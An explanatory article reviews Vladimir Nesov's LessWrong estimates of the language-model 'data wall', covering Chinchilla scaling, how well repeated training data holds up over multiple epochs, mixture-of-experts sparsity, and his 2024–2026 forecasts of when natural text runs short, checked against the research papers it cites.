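# Vladimir Nesov on the data wall and training on repeated data

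## What is the data wall, and what does Nesov mean by it?

The "data wall" is a predicted limit on the growth of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have made these models more capable partly by training them on more text, but the amount of text people have written is limited. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, published a first forecast of the shortage in 2022, and people have argued since then about when it will arrive and how much it will matter.

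Vladimir Nesov writes about this question on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, an ongoing series of short notes, he estimates the size, cost and hardware of coming models, usually with a few lines of arithmetic that readers can check. His other comments, collected under *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*, also cover decision theory.

### How pretraining uses text and compute

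Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model and uses the most text. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The loss measures the prediction error, and it is lower when the model gave the correct token a higher probability. The loss falls over trillions of tokens, and a model with a lower loss generally does better on other tasks too.

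Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training algorithm calculates the correction. Training compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the size of the model means halving the amount of text.

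### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to split compute between model size and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of model sizes at each. Models that were too small lacked capacity, and models that were too large saw too little text, so each budget had an intermediate, compute-optimal size at which loss was lowest. As budgets grew, the best parameter count rose with the 0.49 power of compute and the best token count with the 0.51 power. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. An influential earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponents at 0.73 and 0.27, which encouraged developers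 to build ever larger models while still training on around 300 billion tokens.

For one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Minimising L for a fixed C = 6ND gives the condition αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. Because α and β turn out to be about equal, D/N is about the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and gets a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, with both exponents near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A.

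Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Their projections also show how compute and text grow together:

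| Parameters | Compute-optimal tokens | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.21 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 1.23 × 10²² |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ |

Training the model with 1 billion parameters on its 20.2 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20.2 billion operations, the figure in the table. If the developer obtains ten times as much text, training the same small model on all of it would be a poor use of compute, because the penalty for its small size would remain. The best model for 205 billion tokens has 10 billion parameters. Parameters and tokens both grow about tenfold, so the compute needed grows about a hundredfold.

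A hundred times the compute calls for only ten times the text, and Nesov's case in 2024 rested on this asymmetry. In general, a compute-optimal run on D tokens takes 6D²/r FLOPs, where r is the number of tokens per parameter. Because compute grows with the square of D, the supply of text lasts longer than it would if the two grew in proportion. If r rises, the text can run out sooner, since doubling r halves the compute needed to use up the same amount.

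The value of r is also not well known at large scale. If tokens grow with the 0.54 power of compute, the ratio rises slowly. Nesov calculated in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* that it would then reach about 40 at the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Data quality matters too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result, reports that other researchers also found roughly proportional growth, but that one group got a lower best ratio with better data. The formula also has a limit that bears directly on the data wall. It applies only to text the model has not seen before, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model for less than one epoch, or full pass over the dataset.

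Many developers also deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal ratio calls for, because smaller models cost less to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice as deliberate overtraining. Nesov estimates that a model with a third of the parameters needs ten times the tokens, and roughly three times the compute, to reach about the same loss. Because the amount of text needed grows much faster than the compute, he expects small models to reach the data wall first.

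### Dense models and mixtures of experts

So far "parameters" has meant all the parameters in the model, which is right for a dense model, where every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are the active parameters. Sparsity is the total number of parameters divided by the active number, so in a model with 8x sparsity, one parameter in eight is active. Nesov guesses in his shortform that the leading models of 2026 have about 1 trillion active parameters out of 10 trillion, or 10x sparsity.

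An MoE model uses only its active parameters to process a given token, so N in the formula C ≈ 6ND counts only active parameters, as does "tokens per parameter". MoE models appeal to developers because a large one can be trained with the compute of a much smaller dense model. The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, so their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not automatically apply to MoE models.

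### What "running out of data" can mean

People who say AI is running out of data may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

People who speak of a data wall may mean that no unused training text is left. JustisMills wrote in *The Data Wall is Important* (2024), the LessWrong post that Nesov answered, that the best models had trained on close to all the high-quality data available. A commenter objected that developers mostly draw on Common Crawl, a free public copy of part of the web, and that Google's index is perhaps ten times larger. Another guessed that the pages missing from Common Crawl are mostly poor ones, and added that private messages and internal documents probably outweigh the public web. A third accepted the point about size but argued that a factor of ten still leaves the wall close, given how fast the industry is scaling.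 Under the Chinchilla law, ten times as much usable text supports a hundred times the compute, so I would not call the difference small, though much depends on how much of the extra text is usable.

A different claim is that a compute-optimal run needs more text than exists. Whether this is true depends on the compute budget. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives an early example: by the Chinchilla ratio, a model with 530 billion parameters should train on 11 trillion tokens, far more than exists in most languages. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their co-author Tamay Besiroglu told Fortune (2024) that developers who hit such limits "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". A developer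 who is short of text can still train a larger model on too few tokens, but less efficiently. By Nesov's estimate, GPT-3 (2020), with about a tenth of the compute-optimal tokens for its size, needed only about twice the compute that a well-balanced model would have needed for the same loss.

The strongest claim is that further training stops improving the model, which neither of the other two implies. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for limited text keeps shrinking as D grows. With β near 0.35, each tenfold increase in fresh text removes a little over half of the remaining penalty. Nesov makes this distinction in his shortform, writing that strongly diminishing returns are not a plateau. A commenter on his 2025 post *Slowdown After 2028* suggested that the gains continue because the world contains a huge number of rare things, some of which appear once in a hundred billion tokens,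 and a model needs ever more text to see them often enough to learn them. These arguments concern fresh text, and experiments are needed to tell whether the gains continue when text is repeated.

### The exchange of June 2024

JustisMills published the post on June 10, 2024, four days after Epoch AI's new estimate. It is more careful than its title suggests. JustisMills argued that great datasets matter more at the margin than extra compute or better algorithms, and that fresh data was about to run out. The post considered two ways around the problem. The first was for models to write their own training data, much as chess programs improve by playing against themselves. But a chess game ends in a clear win or loss, and a model that imitates human text has no such signal, so it may amplify its own mistakes. The second was to find ways for models to learn far more from the same text, which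 human brains show is possible in principle.

JustisMills knew of no public evidence that any company had managed either. AI executives' confidence was poor evidence, since they would have to sound confident to keep investors whether or not they had a solution. JustisMills concluded that rumours could not settle the matter, but did not claim that progress would stop. Even if the wall held, JustisMills thought, improvements to models at the level of GPT-4 would probably have large economic effects.

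Nesov replied in the comments that there was no literal wall, because developers can train on the same text more than once. He relied on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which found that training on the same text for up to four epochs works almost as well as training on fresh text. He then applied the Chinchilla law to the total number of tokens, including repeats. If a developer goes over a dataset four times and the repeats count in full, the run can use about sixteen times as much compute as a single pass. He concluded that public text was already enough for training runs costing $100 billion, and that companies would run out of compute and money before data.

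Nesov gave two reasons why so few people talked about repetition. Developers still had enough unique text for the models of the day, and until recently most of them had believed that repeating it did serious harm. Developers already repeated data where text was scarcer, such as in training StarCoder 2, a model for writing code, for up to five epochs.

He limited the argument to developers who want the most capable model for their compute, which excludes those who overtrain small models to make them cheap to run. He also assumed that AI agents able to work alone on long projects would not arrive first. If they did, he expected them to speed up the invention of better algorithms, making plain scaling less important.

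This is a good answer to the claim that the text has run out, and a fair one to the claim that compute-optimal runs will need more text than exists. JustisMills had asked for something better than rumour, and published experiments on repetition had been available for a year. But the reply gave no calculation for the $100 billion figure, and it assumed that the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would stay low and that results from small experiments would hold for much larger runs. Nesov soon grew more careful about the ratio. Later in 2024, he complained that a podcast discussing the data wall had applied 20 tokens per parameter too broadly and had also ignored repetition, two errors that partly cancel out.

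In the rest of his June comment, Nesov argued that what people called a data wall was mostly a wish for better training from each token, whether a person or a model had written it. He called this a matter of compute efficiency, meaning a better model for the same number of FLOPs, rather than of using less outside text. A method that improves the quality of training data would be useful even with unlimited unique text, because a developer could build a smarter model with less compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had similarly speculated in 2022 that larger datasets would help only if their quality was high. More recent arguments about data have also moved away from counting web pages. For instance, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades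 to collect.

By May 2025, in *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov had come to expect that natural text would run short after all.

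## How many times can the same text be used?

If natural text runs short, how far the existing supply goes will depend on how many times models can usefully train on it. Nesov takes his figures from the 2023 paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. Later researchers, using other data and training settings, have reached different conclusions about how fast repeated text loses its value and when it starts to do harm.

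### The 2023 experiments

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 dense models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens. The text came from C4, a filtered copy of part of the web. In one set of runs they fixed model size and compute and varied only the number of unique tokens, so a run with a quarter of the text made four passes, or epochs, over it. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion unique tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not drop significantly up to about four epochs.

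They then adapted the Chinchilla formula to allow for repetition. Suppose that on each pass a model learns a fixed share of what it has not yet learned from a token. Each further pass is then worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the total value of all the passes is approximately:

D′ = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would have been as useful in a single pass. The constant R\* sets how slowly repeated tokens lose their value, and the best fit to their runs was about 15.4. Repeated tokens count almost in full when R is small, but as R grows, D′ levels off at about 16.4 times U.

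Training for five epochs repeats the data four times, so R is 4 and the formula gives the equivalent of 4.5 datasets of fresh text. Nesov has considered 14 epochs for a run in 2028 or 2029, which would be worth 9.8 datasets, and in October 2024 he assumed 20, which would be worth 11.9. The fifth epoch adds about 0.8 of a dataset and the twentieth adds 0.3, although both use the same amount of compute.

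### Nesov's reading of the results

In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov wrote that training on the same text for about 5 epochs works about as well as training on 5 times as much unique text, and that about 15 epochs still work reasonably well. He estimated that more epochs start to make the model worse at about 60, but thought the model might improve again after hundreds.

The figure of 5 is slightly high, since the paper's claim covers only up to four epochs. But five epochs are still worth about 4.5 datasets of unique text, and having 4.5 instead of 5 raises the part of the loss that comes from limited text by only about 4%. The figure of 15 also matches the paper, which reports meaningful gains up to around 16 epochs. By then, though, much of the compute adds little, since 15 epochs are worth about 10 datasets.

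The evidence for 60 epochs is much narrower. It comes from models with 146 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens, where the loss was lowest at 59 epochs. A compute-optimal model for one pass over that much text would have about 7 million parameters. The best results took roughly 7,000 times the compute of that single pass, so the experiment shows how much a developer can extract from scarce text with almost no limit on compute. In larger runs, Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through training at 44 epochs, so there is little reason to treat 60 as a limit at other scales.

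Nesov's suggestion about hundreds of epochs is based on training with the same 100 million tokens. Every model's loss had risen at 200 epochs and then fell again with further training, a pattern called double descent. A fall from that peak does not mean the model became better than it was at 59 epochs. Nesov offered this only as a possibility, and forecasts should not rely on it.

### When more epochs do harm

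In the 2023 formula, repeated text loses its value but never makes the model worse. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues set out to measure the harm directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict how the longer runs would have performed with fresh text. They treated the gap between the predicted and actual results as the harm done by repetition.

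This cost rose with the size of the model and fell with the amount of unique text. In its simplest form, they add one term to the Chinchilla formula:

penalty = P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters and P is a constant estimated from the runs. Repeated tokens still count as training data elsewhere in the formula, so each extra epoch brings a benefit as well as a penalty. The penalty is for overfitting, in which the model learns the particular passages in its training data at the expense of patterns that hold for other text. In a more detailed version of the formula, the penalty grows with the 1.7 power of R, so doubling the repetitions roughly triples it.

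Lovelace and colleagues fitted the older effective-data formula to their runs and got an R\* of 7.8, about half the 2023 value. This estimate calls for some caution because the formula explained only 58% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 95% for their one-term penalty.

They also used each formula to choose a model size and number of epochs, then trained models with those settings. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better.

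| Training FLOPs | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2023 formula | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10¹⁹ | With the penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | With the penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

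Doubling the compute made the model worse with the two older formulas but helped with the new one, because the extra compute went into a larger model trained for fewer passes. Nesov later took a rule of thumb from this paper.

How much repetition a model can tolerate also depends on the training settings. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages memorisation. Raising it to ten times the standard strength cut P by about 70%. The stronger setting made single-epoch models worse at every compute budget, but it helped once text was scarce enough. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the recommended model reached a perplexity of 16.63 with strong weight decay and 18.16 without it. A developer planning many epochs would presumably choose settings suited to repetition, so results from standard settings may understate what is possible.

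### Larger models or more epochs?

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers who are short of text to favour smaller models and more epochs. Their formula also had a constant for parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for a single pass over the unique text. They estimated it at 5.3, compared with 15.4 for repeated tokens, so extra parameters appeared to lose their value sooner than extra epochs.

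Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the baseline, the loss a model would have reached without repetition, which researchers need in order to measure how much repetition hurts. The 2023 team estimated the baseline from Hoffmann and colleagues' results on C4 instead of from its own single-epoch runs, which repeated no data. Hoffmann's group had processed C4 differently and used different training code. The baseline estimated from its results explained only 71% of the variation among 29 of the 2023 team's single-epoch runs. A baseline fitted to those runs explained 99%.

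The constant for extra parameters had been compensating for the error in the baseline. Correcting the baseline raised the constant from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means that extra parameters kept almost all their value. The optimum under the same 2023 formula then shifts to larger models and fewer epochs.

This convincingly explains what went wrong in the fit, but some evidence for the older advice remains. The 2023 team also tested that advice with a run on 25 billion unique tokens, 50 times as many as in the table above. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size. For that amount of unique data, however, the corrected formula favours a larger model than the Chinchilla law does. The question needs another direct test at that scale or above.

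Nesov inferred from the 2023 results that repetition might raise the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of two or three. The best run in the table trained a model with 2.2 billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens in total, less than one token per parameter. If the newer advice holds for large models, a developer short of text should use fewer tokens per parameter, and would need less text for a given amount of compute than Nesov assumed.

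The reanalysis also raises the estimated value of repetition. R\* is now 23.8 on the 2023 team's own data, with a corrected baseline and runs of up to 64 epochs. The next table shows how many datasets' worth of fresh text each estimate implies.

| Runs used for the estimate | R\* | 5 epochs | 14 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 runs, original baseline | 15.4 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| 2023 runs, corrected baseline | 23.8 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
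| 2026 runs, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 2026 runs, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 11.4 |

The estimates for five epochs are close together, so Nesov's lowest figure is his safest. At 20 epochs, the highest estimate is nearly twice the lowest. The formula used for all the estimates does not account for overfitting.

### Do the results hold at frontier scale?

The largest dataset in the 2023 experiments had 178 billion unique tokens. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two models released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* pointed to this gap and argued that huge datasets already repeat their content in different words. A model may learn no more about the Schrödinger equation from twenty explanations than from ten explanations read twice. The commenter guessed that a dataset of 10 trillion tokens might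 be repeated only once before the returns began to fall.

The reply, apparently Nesov's, was that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this, since fresh text continues to provide returns however unoriginal it is. That is a fair answer about fresh text, but the commenter was asking whether *repeated* text loses its value sooner in a larger dataset. It doesn't necessarily, because if much of the fresh text is redundant too, a developer gives up less by repeating old text instead.

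Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found the opposite of what the commenter expected. They first studied linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly, and asked how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match K epochs on the original. In their main case, each epoch is worth almost as much as a pass over the same amount of new data, as long as K is much smaller than the logarithm of the dataset's size. For larger K, the benefit levels off at a value that also grows with that logarithm.

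They then trained a language model with about 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens, and recorded the number of epochs at which the average epoch became worth less than 75% of a pass over new data. This number was higher for larger datasets. It was roughly 0.80 log N + 5.21, where N is the number of unique tokens in billions, or about four to six epochs for the datasets they tested. The 2023 formula with its original constant gives about 11 epochs for a dataset of any size.

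With natural logarithms, extending Yan and colleagues' line to 50 trillion tokens would give about 14 epochs. That would support Nesov's view, but it extrapolates across a 25,000-fold increase in dataset size. Yan and colleagues also kept the model the same size, whereas frontier developers enlarge the model along with the dataset. In Lovelace and colleagues' detailed formula, more text also makes repetition safer for a fixed model, but doubling both the model and the dataset raises the penalty for the same number of epochs by about 40%. With strong weight decay, the penalty stays about the same. The two papers are therefore compatible, but Lovelace and colleagues' is more relevant to frontier training and less encouraging. They caution that they cannot confirm their exponents at that scale, and their multi-epoch runs used at most 800 million unique tokens.

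Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) also found some direct evidence of hidden repetition. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, they compared the parameter changes that a document and its translation would cause in training. In weak models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as the language. As models got stronger, the two texts pushed the parameters in increasingly similar directions, so the translation taught the model less that was new. The team also measured how similar documents were to their nearest neighbours in a collection of 192 million web documents, after exact and near copies had been removed. In very large samples, close matches in meaning became common much faster than the trend in smaller samples predicted.

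To see the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues drew documents repeatedly from limited pools. This hardly hurt small models, but the losses of larger ones rose quickly. A developer who tests repetition only on small models could therefore underestimate the harm in the main run. However, the largest of these models had only 344 million parameters and was too small to recognise when different texts have the same meaning, so the researchers used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. They also showed that large datasets contain more hidden repetition than small ones, but did not measure for how many epochs a dataset of trillions of tokens remains useful.

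It is also unclear how these results apply to sparse models. The 2023 experiments and those of Lovelace and colleagues all used dense models. The penalty that Lovelace and colleagues propose depends on the number of parameters, which in an MoE model could mean either the active parameters or the total. At the 10x sparsity that Nesov guesses for the leading models of 2026, this choice would change the simplest form of the penalty tenfold.

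### Repeating only part of the text

In the same LessWrong exchange, the reply that appears to be Nesov's proposed repeating some texts more than others. It called 15 epochs a soft cap, because the extra (possibly synthetic) text needed for a trillion-dollar training system could be worse than a 60th pass over the best tokens.

Nesov's evidence for favouring the best text is a filtering experiment from the 2023 paper. He describes it as discarding half of a dataset and using the other half twice, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept only a quarter. From about 178 billion tokens, they selected the 44 billion that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on them for nearly two epochs. The resulting model did better on language tasks than one trained for the same length on unfiltered text. Because they kept only a quarter, the experiment supports strict selection somewhat more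 strongly than Nesov's version does. But a result from two epochs is weak evidence for his suggestion that 50 trillion selected tokens used five times might beat 250 trillion used once.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repeating a small fraction of the data at the wrong frequency could severely damage a model. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, tested training sets in which repeated documents made up 10% of the tokens. Repeating a medium-sized set of documents a moderate number of times did more harm than repeating a large set a few times or a small set very often. At the worst point, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition on about 67% of the compute.

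Results are better when the repeated text is scarce and valuable in its own right. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 experiments that mixed a small collection, such as German text or mathematics, with plentiful general text. When they tested the models on the scarce subject, the best number of passes over the small collection reached 15 to 20. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of training in two languages, estimates that adding text in a second language lowered loss as much as having two to three times more unique text in the scarce language.

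These higher figures do not solve Nesov's problem, because Sedova and colleagues attribute the tolerance to a steady supply of fresh general text, which a data wall would cut off. They also found that selection can be too strict. When they repeated only the top 1% of a web collection by quality, the model overfitted, and its loss was 2.80 by 30 billion training tokens, compared with 2.33 for a broader band from the 90th to the 99th percentile.

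## When does Nesov expect text to run short?

In October 2024, May 2025 and mid-2026, Nesov made detailed estimates of when text will run short. All three use the Chinchilla relation, under which a compute-optimal run of C FLOPs needs √(rC/6) tokens, where r is the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Nesov compares this number with the unique tokens he thinks developers can find, and calculates how many epochs would make up the difference.

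### October 2024: 20 epochs of 100 trillion tokens

In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov supposed that developers could find 100 trillion (100T) tokens of useful natural text and train on them 20 times, for a total of 2,000T. To convert this into compute, he needed a value for r. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models implied a ratio of 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, rising slowly with compute. Extending that trend to a much larger run gave about 70, which he roughly doubled to 150 because he thought repetition raises the optimal ratio.

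At 150 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 2,000T tokens would have about 13T parameters. Training it would take about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOPs (6 × 13T × 2,000T), roughly 10,000 times the compute of the original GPT-4. Nesov estimated that this would require 15 million Nvidia B200 chips running for six months, in a system that used 30 gigawatts and cost about $800 billion. He expected later chips to lower the cost and thought a run of this size might not be very far away.

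The value of r was little better than a guess. Experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, extrapolated to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, implied 12 tokens per parameter, while those of another company, Imbue, implied 154. Nesov concluded that r at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200. For 2,000T tokens, a ratio of 20 corresponds to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOPs and a ratio of 200 to 1.2 × 10²⁹.

The number of epochs matters even more, because compute grows with the square of the tokens. At the same ratio, using the text 5 times instead of 20 would cut the supported compute sixteenfold, to 10²⁸ FLOPs. By the 2023 formula for repeated data, 20 passes over 100T tokens are equivalent to only about 1,200T tokens of fresh text. Nesov placed the data wall far away partly because he counted many epochs with poor returns.

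### May 2025: sparse models want more text

By the time he wrote *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov had read *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple measured how sparsity changes the best use of compute. They trained MoE models at fixed budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOPs, varying the total number of parameters and the share that was active. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones, but fewer active parameters.

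When compute is fixed, cutting a model's active parameters by a factor of 1.7 lets it train on 1.7 times as many tokens, which roughly triples the tokens per active parameter. Nesov read from the paper's charts that the best ratio was about 3 times the dense value at 8x sparsity and about 6 times at 32x. Starting from the 40 tokens per parameter in the Llama 3 report, he arrived at 120 tokens per active parameter at 8x sparsity and 240 at 32x.

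*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same direction of change at five compute budgets. The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain. Abnar and colleagues fitted a loss formula to their runs, and for 8x sparsity it implies a factor of about 2.5 at 10²⁰ FLOPs but only 1.8 at 10²¹. The factor keeps shrinking at larger budgets because, in the formula, the benefit of extra inactive parameters fades as models grow. I wouldn't rely on the formula either, since it explained only 68% of the variation among the very sparse models held back to test it. But it is a reason to doubt that factors of 3 and 6 will hold in runs millions of times larger.

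With the new ratios, Nesov worked out what future runs would need:

| Training run | Tokens wanted at 8x sparsity | Tokens wanted at 32x sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs (2026) | 280T | 400T |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs (2028–2029) | 1,000T | 1,400T |

The 2026 run looked manageable at 8x sparsity, since 46T unique tokens used 6 times would cover it. The later run, on a $140 billion training system, would need 1,400T tokens and did not look manageable. Those tokens might come from 14 epochs of 100T, but Nesov doubted this would work well and expected companies to use the compute for other things, such as training on video.

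At 240 tokens per parameter, the 2,000T tokens of October 2024 would still support a run of 10²⁹ FLOPs, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁹ before. Nesov's conclusion changed more than this calculation did, mainly because he had counted on 20 epochs in 2024 and was now sceptical of 14.

### Mid-2026: a shortfall from 2027

Nesov's 2026 forecast assumes up to 200T unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. He expects a leading model of 2026 to use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs at 8x sparsity, which requires 1.3T active parameters and 160T tokens, within the assumed supply. A 2027 model would need 350T tokens, 1.75 times the assumed maximum, and the gap grows every year after that.

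In 2025 he had covered the whole gap with extra epochs. He now divides it equally between extra epochs and a larger model. If the data shortfall is s, the developer trains a model with √s times the compute-optimal number of active parameters for √s epochs. Total compute stays the same. Writing N for the compute-optimal number of active parameters, D for the compute-optimal tokens and U for the unique tokens, the run costs:

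6 × (√s × N) × (√s × U) = 6 × N × (s × U) = 6ND

The last step works because s is D/U. The rule gives the forecast below. Nesov assumes 8x sparsity for 2027 and 30x from 2028, when he expects the hardware for running models to have room for more parameters.

| Year | Training FLOPs | Tokens wanted | Data shortfall | Active parameters, unlimited data | Active parameters, under the rule | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
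| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350T | 1.75x | 2.9T | 3.8T | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900T | 4.5x | 3.7T | 7.9T | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800T | 8.5x | 7.4T | 22T | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000T | 10x | 8.3T | 26T | 3.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000T | 15x | 12T | 48T | 3.9 |

(The 2029 shortfall should be 9x by his own figures, which makes little difference to the result.)

Under this rule, the number of tokens per active parameter falls by the same factor as the data falls short. The 2028 model would train on about 53 tokens per active parameter instead of 240, and the 2031 model on about 16, fewer than Chinchilla's 20.

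Nesov's forecast for 2028 fell from 14 epochs to about 2 for three reasons. He lowered his estimate of compute from 5 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, which reduces the tokens needed from 1,400T to 900T, or 9 epochs of 100T. He doubled the supply to 200T, which reduces the 9 epochs to 4.5. He also assumed that a larger model would make up half of the shortfall (on a logarithmic scale), which leaves 2.1 epochs. The supply of text is still the 100T he assumed in 2025. The other 100T is other kinds of data, and he gives no evidence that a token of video is worth as much to a language model as a token of text. If only text counts, the shortage has already begun, because the 2026 model needs 160T tokens.

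Nesov expects progress to continue despite the shortage. His 2028 model uses 15 times the compute of the 2026 one, and he estimates that its greater sparsity doubles the gain. He guesses that the lack of data might reduce this combined 30-fold gain to about 20-fold. Epoch AI reached a compatible conclusion with a simple model based on the Chinchilla law. It found that with the dataset fixed at 300T tokens, making models larger could still deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute in ordinary scaling before the gains leveled off.

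### Does the rule fit the experiments?

Nesov based the rule on 2026 experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, who found that a developer short of text should often use a larger model rather than train for more epochs. He took their results to suggest that when a developer has only 1/25 of the data it needs, the best choice is a model 5 times larger than usual, trained for 5 epochs.

Their comparison of standard and strong weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation, allows a rough check. The table below compares the rule with the settings their formula recommended, using 20 tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio.

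| Unique tokens | Training FLOPs | Data shortfall | Nesov's rule | Strong weight decay | Standard weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 13x | 0.56B, 3.6 epochs | 0.35B, 6 epochs | 0.35B, 6 epochs |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 16x | 0.82B, 4.0 epochs | 0.55B, 6 epochs | 0.7B, 5 epochs |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23x | 1.4B, 4.8 epochs | 1B, 6 epochs | 3B, 2 epochs |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 12x | 0.98B, 3.4 epochs | 0.83B, 4 epochs | 0.7B, 5 epochs |
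| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 20x | 2.2B, 4.5 epochs | 2.5B, 4 epochs | 5B, 2 epochs |

(B = billion parameters.)

With strong weight decay, the rule does fairly well, especially in the last row. With standard weight decay, it fails at the largest shortfalls, where the formula gives a model about ten times the usual size and only 2 epochs. The strong setting is the better guide here because it produced the better model in both cases. For example, on 250 million tokens at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, it reached a perplexity of 20.34, against 23.13 for the standard setting.

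Even with strong weight decay, the recommended number of epochs does not follow the square root of the shortfall. For 250 million tokens, the recommendation stays at 6 epochs while the shortfall nearly doubles. The comparison also includes no shortfall below about 12x, although most of Nesov's forecasts are below that. He acknowledged that the paper has no experimental data for a shortfall of 4x and offered the equal split as a guess for that case.

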